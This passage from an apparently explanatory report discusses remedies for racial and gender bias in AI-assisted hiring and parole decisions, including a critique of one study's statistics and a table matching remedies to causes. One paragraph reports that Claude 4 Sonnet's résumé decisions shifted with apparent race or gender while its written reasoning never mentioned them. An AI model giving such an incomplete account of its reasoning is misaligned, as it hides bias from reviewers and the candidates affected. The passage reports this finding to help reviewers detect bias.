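To test a possible remedy, researchers gave some participants an Implicit Association Test about race and status before they screened résumés and gave it to others afterward. The main reported result was that taking the test first raised choices that went against stereotypes by 13%. For high-status jobs, participants who took it first favored Black candidates about 13 percentage points more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants'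 test scores did not help predict their choices, so any effect may have come from the reminder about race. The test might also have revealed to participants what the researchers were studying.

Another idea is to warn reviewers about the model's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people granted or denied parole to candidates with made-up profiles and photographs of real faces. The participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts.

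For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between the denial rates for Black and white candidates, regardless of which group did worse. The average gap fell from 27.1 points to 18.8 with the AI and 14.4 with the chart. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. A gap measured this way shrinks with more decisions, even if nobody is biased, because chance differences even out. The last column shows the average gap if everyone had decided by flipping a coin.

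| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap (points) | Gap from coin flips (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation run before the study. But the coin flips reproduce the racial gaps almost exactly, so the study's result is not good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants followed the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and they found the version with the chart harder to use.

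Reviewers may not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning that race or gender affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A reviewer who wants to form an independent opinion should probably judge the application before seeing the AI's recommendation, and without the photograph or video.

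### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each remedy acts at a particular point, so the right choice depends on how the reaction enters the decision.

| How appearance influences the decision | Remedies that act there | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reacts to a name or photograph | Mandatory anonymous applications | Reactions at the interview; loss of useful context |
| An interviewer reacts to a face | Structured interviews; voice interviews | Some reaction to looks, or to accent |
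| Raters' reactions enter the training data | Measured performance; ratings from transcripts; affective normalization | Unequal treatment at work; errors in measuring feelings |
| The model receives a face or voice | Removing video and audio; the EU ban, if the model infers emotions | Clues to race in the text |
| The model infers race from other inputs | Adversarial training; editing its internal numbers | Traits that nobody tried to remove |
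| The model's results differ by race, for any reason | Constraints on selection rates; choosing a less unequal model | Bias within a group, or hidden by equal rates |
| A reviewer follows a biased score | An independent judgment before seeing the score | The reviewer's own reactions |

The manager hiring for the sales job could act at several of these points. Removing the video from the model's inputs would do little to reduce the effect of the manager's unease if the rating of 6 remained in the training data and the applicant's words still gave clues to her race. Rating her from a transcript could prevent the 6, as long as the manager didn't react to her phrasing.
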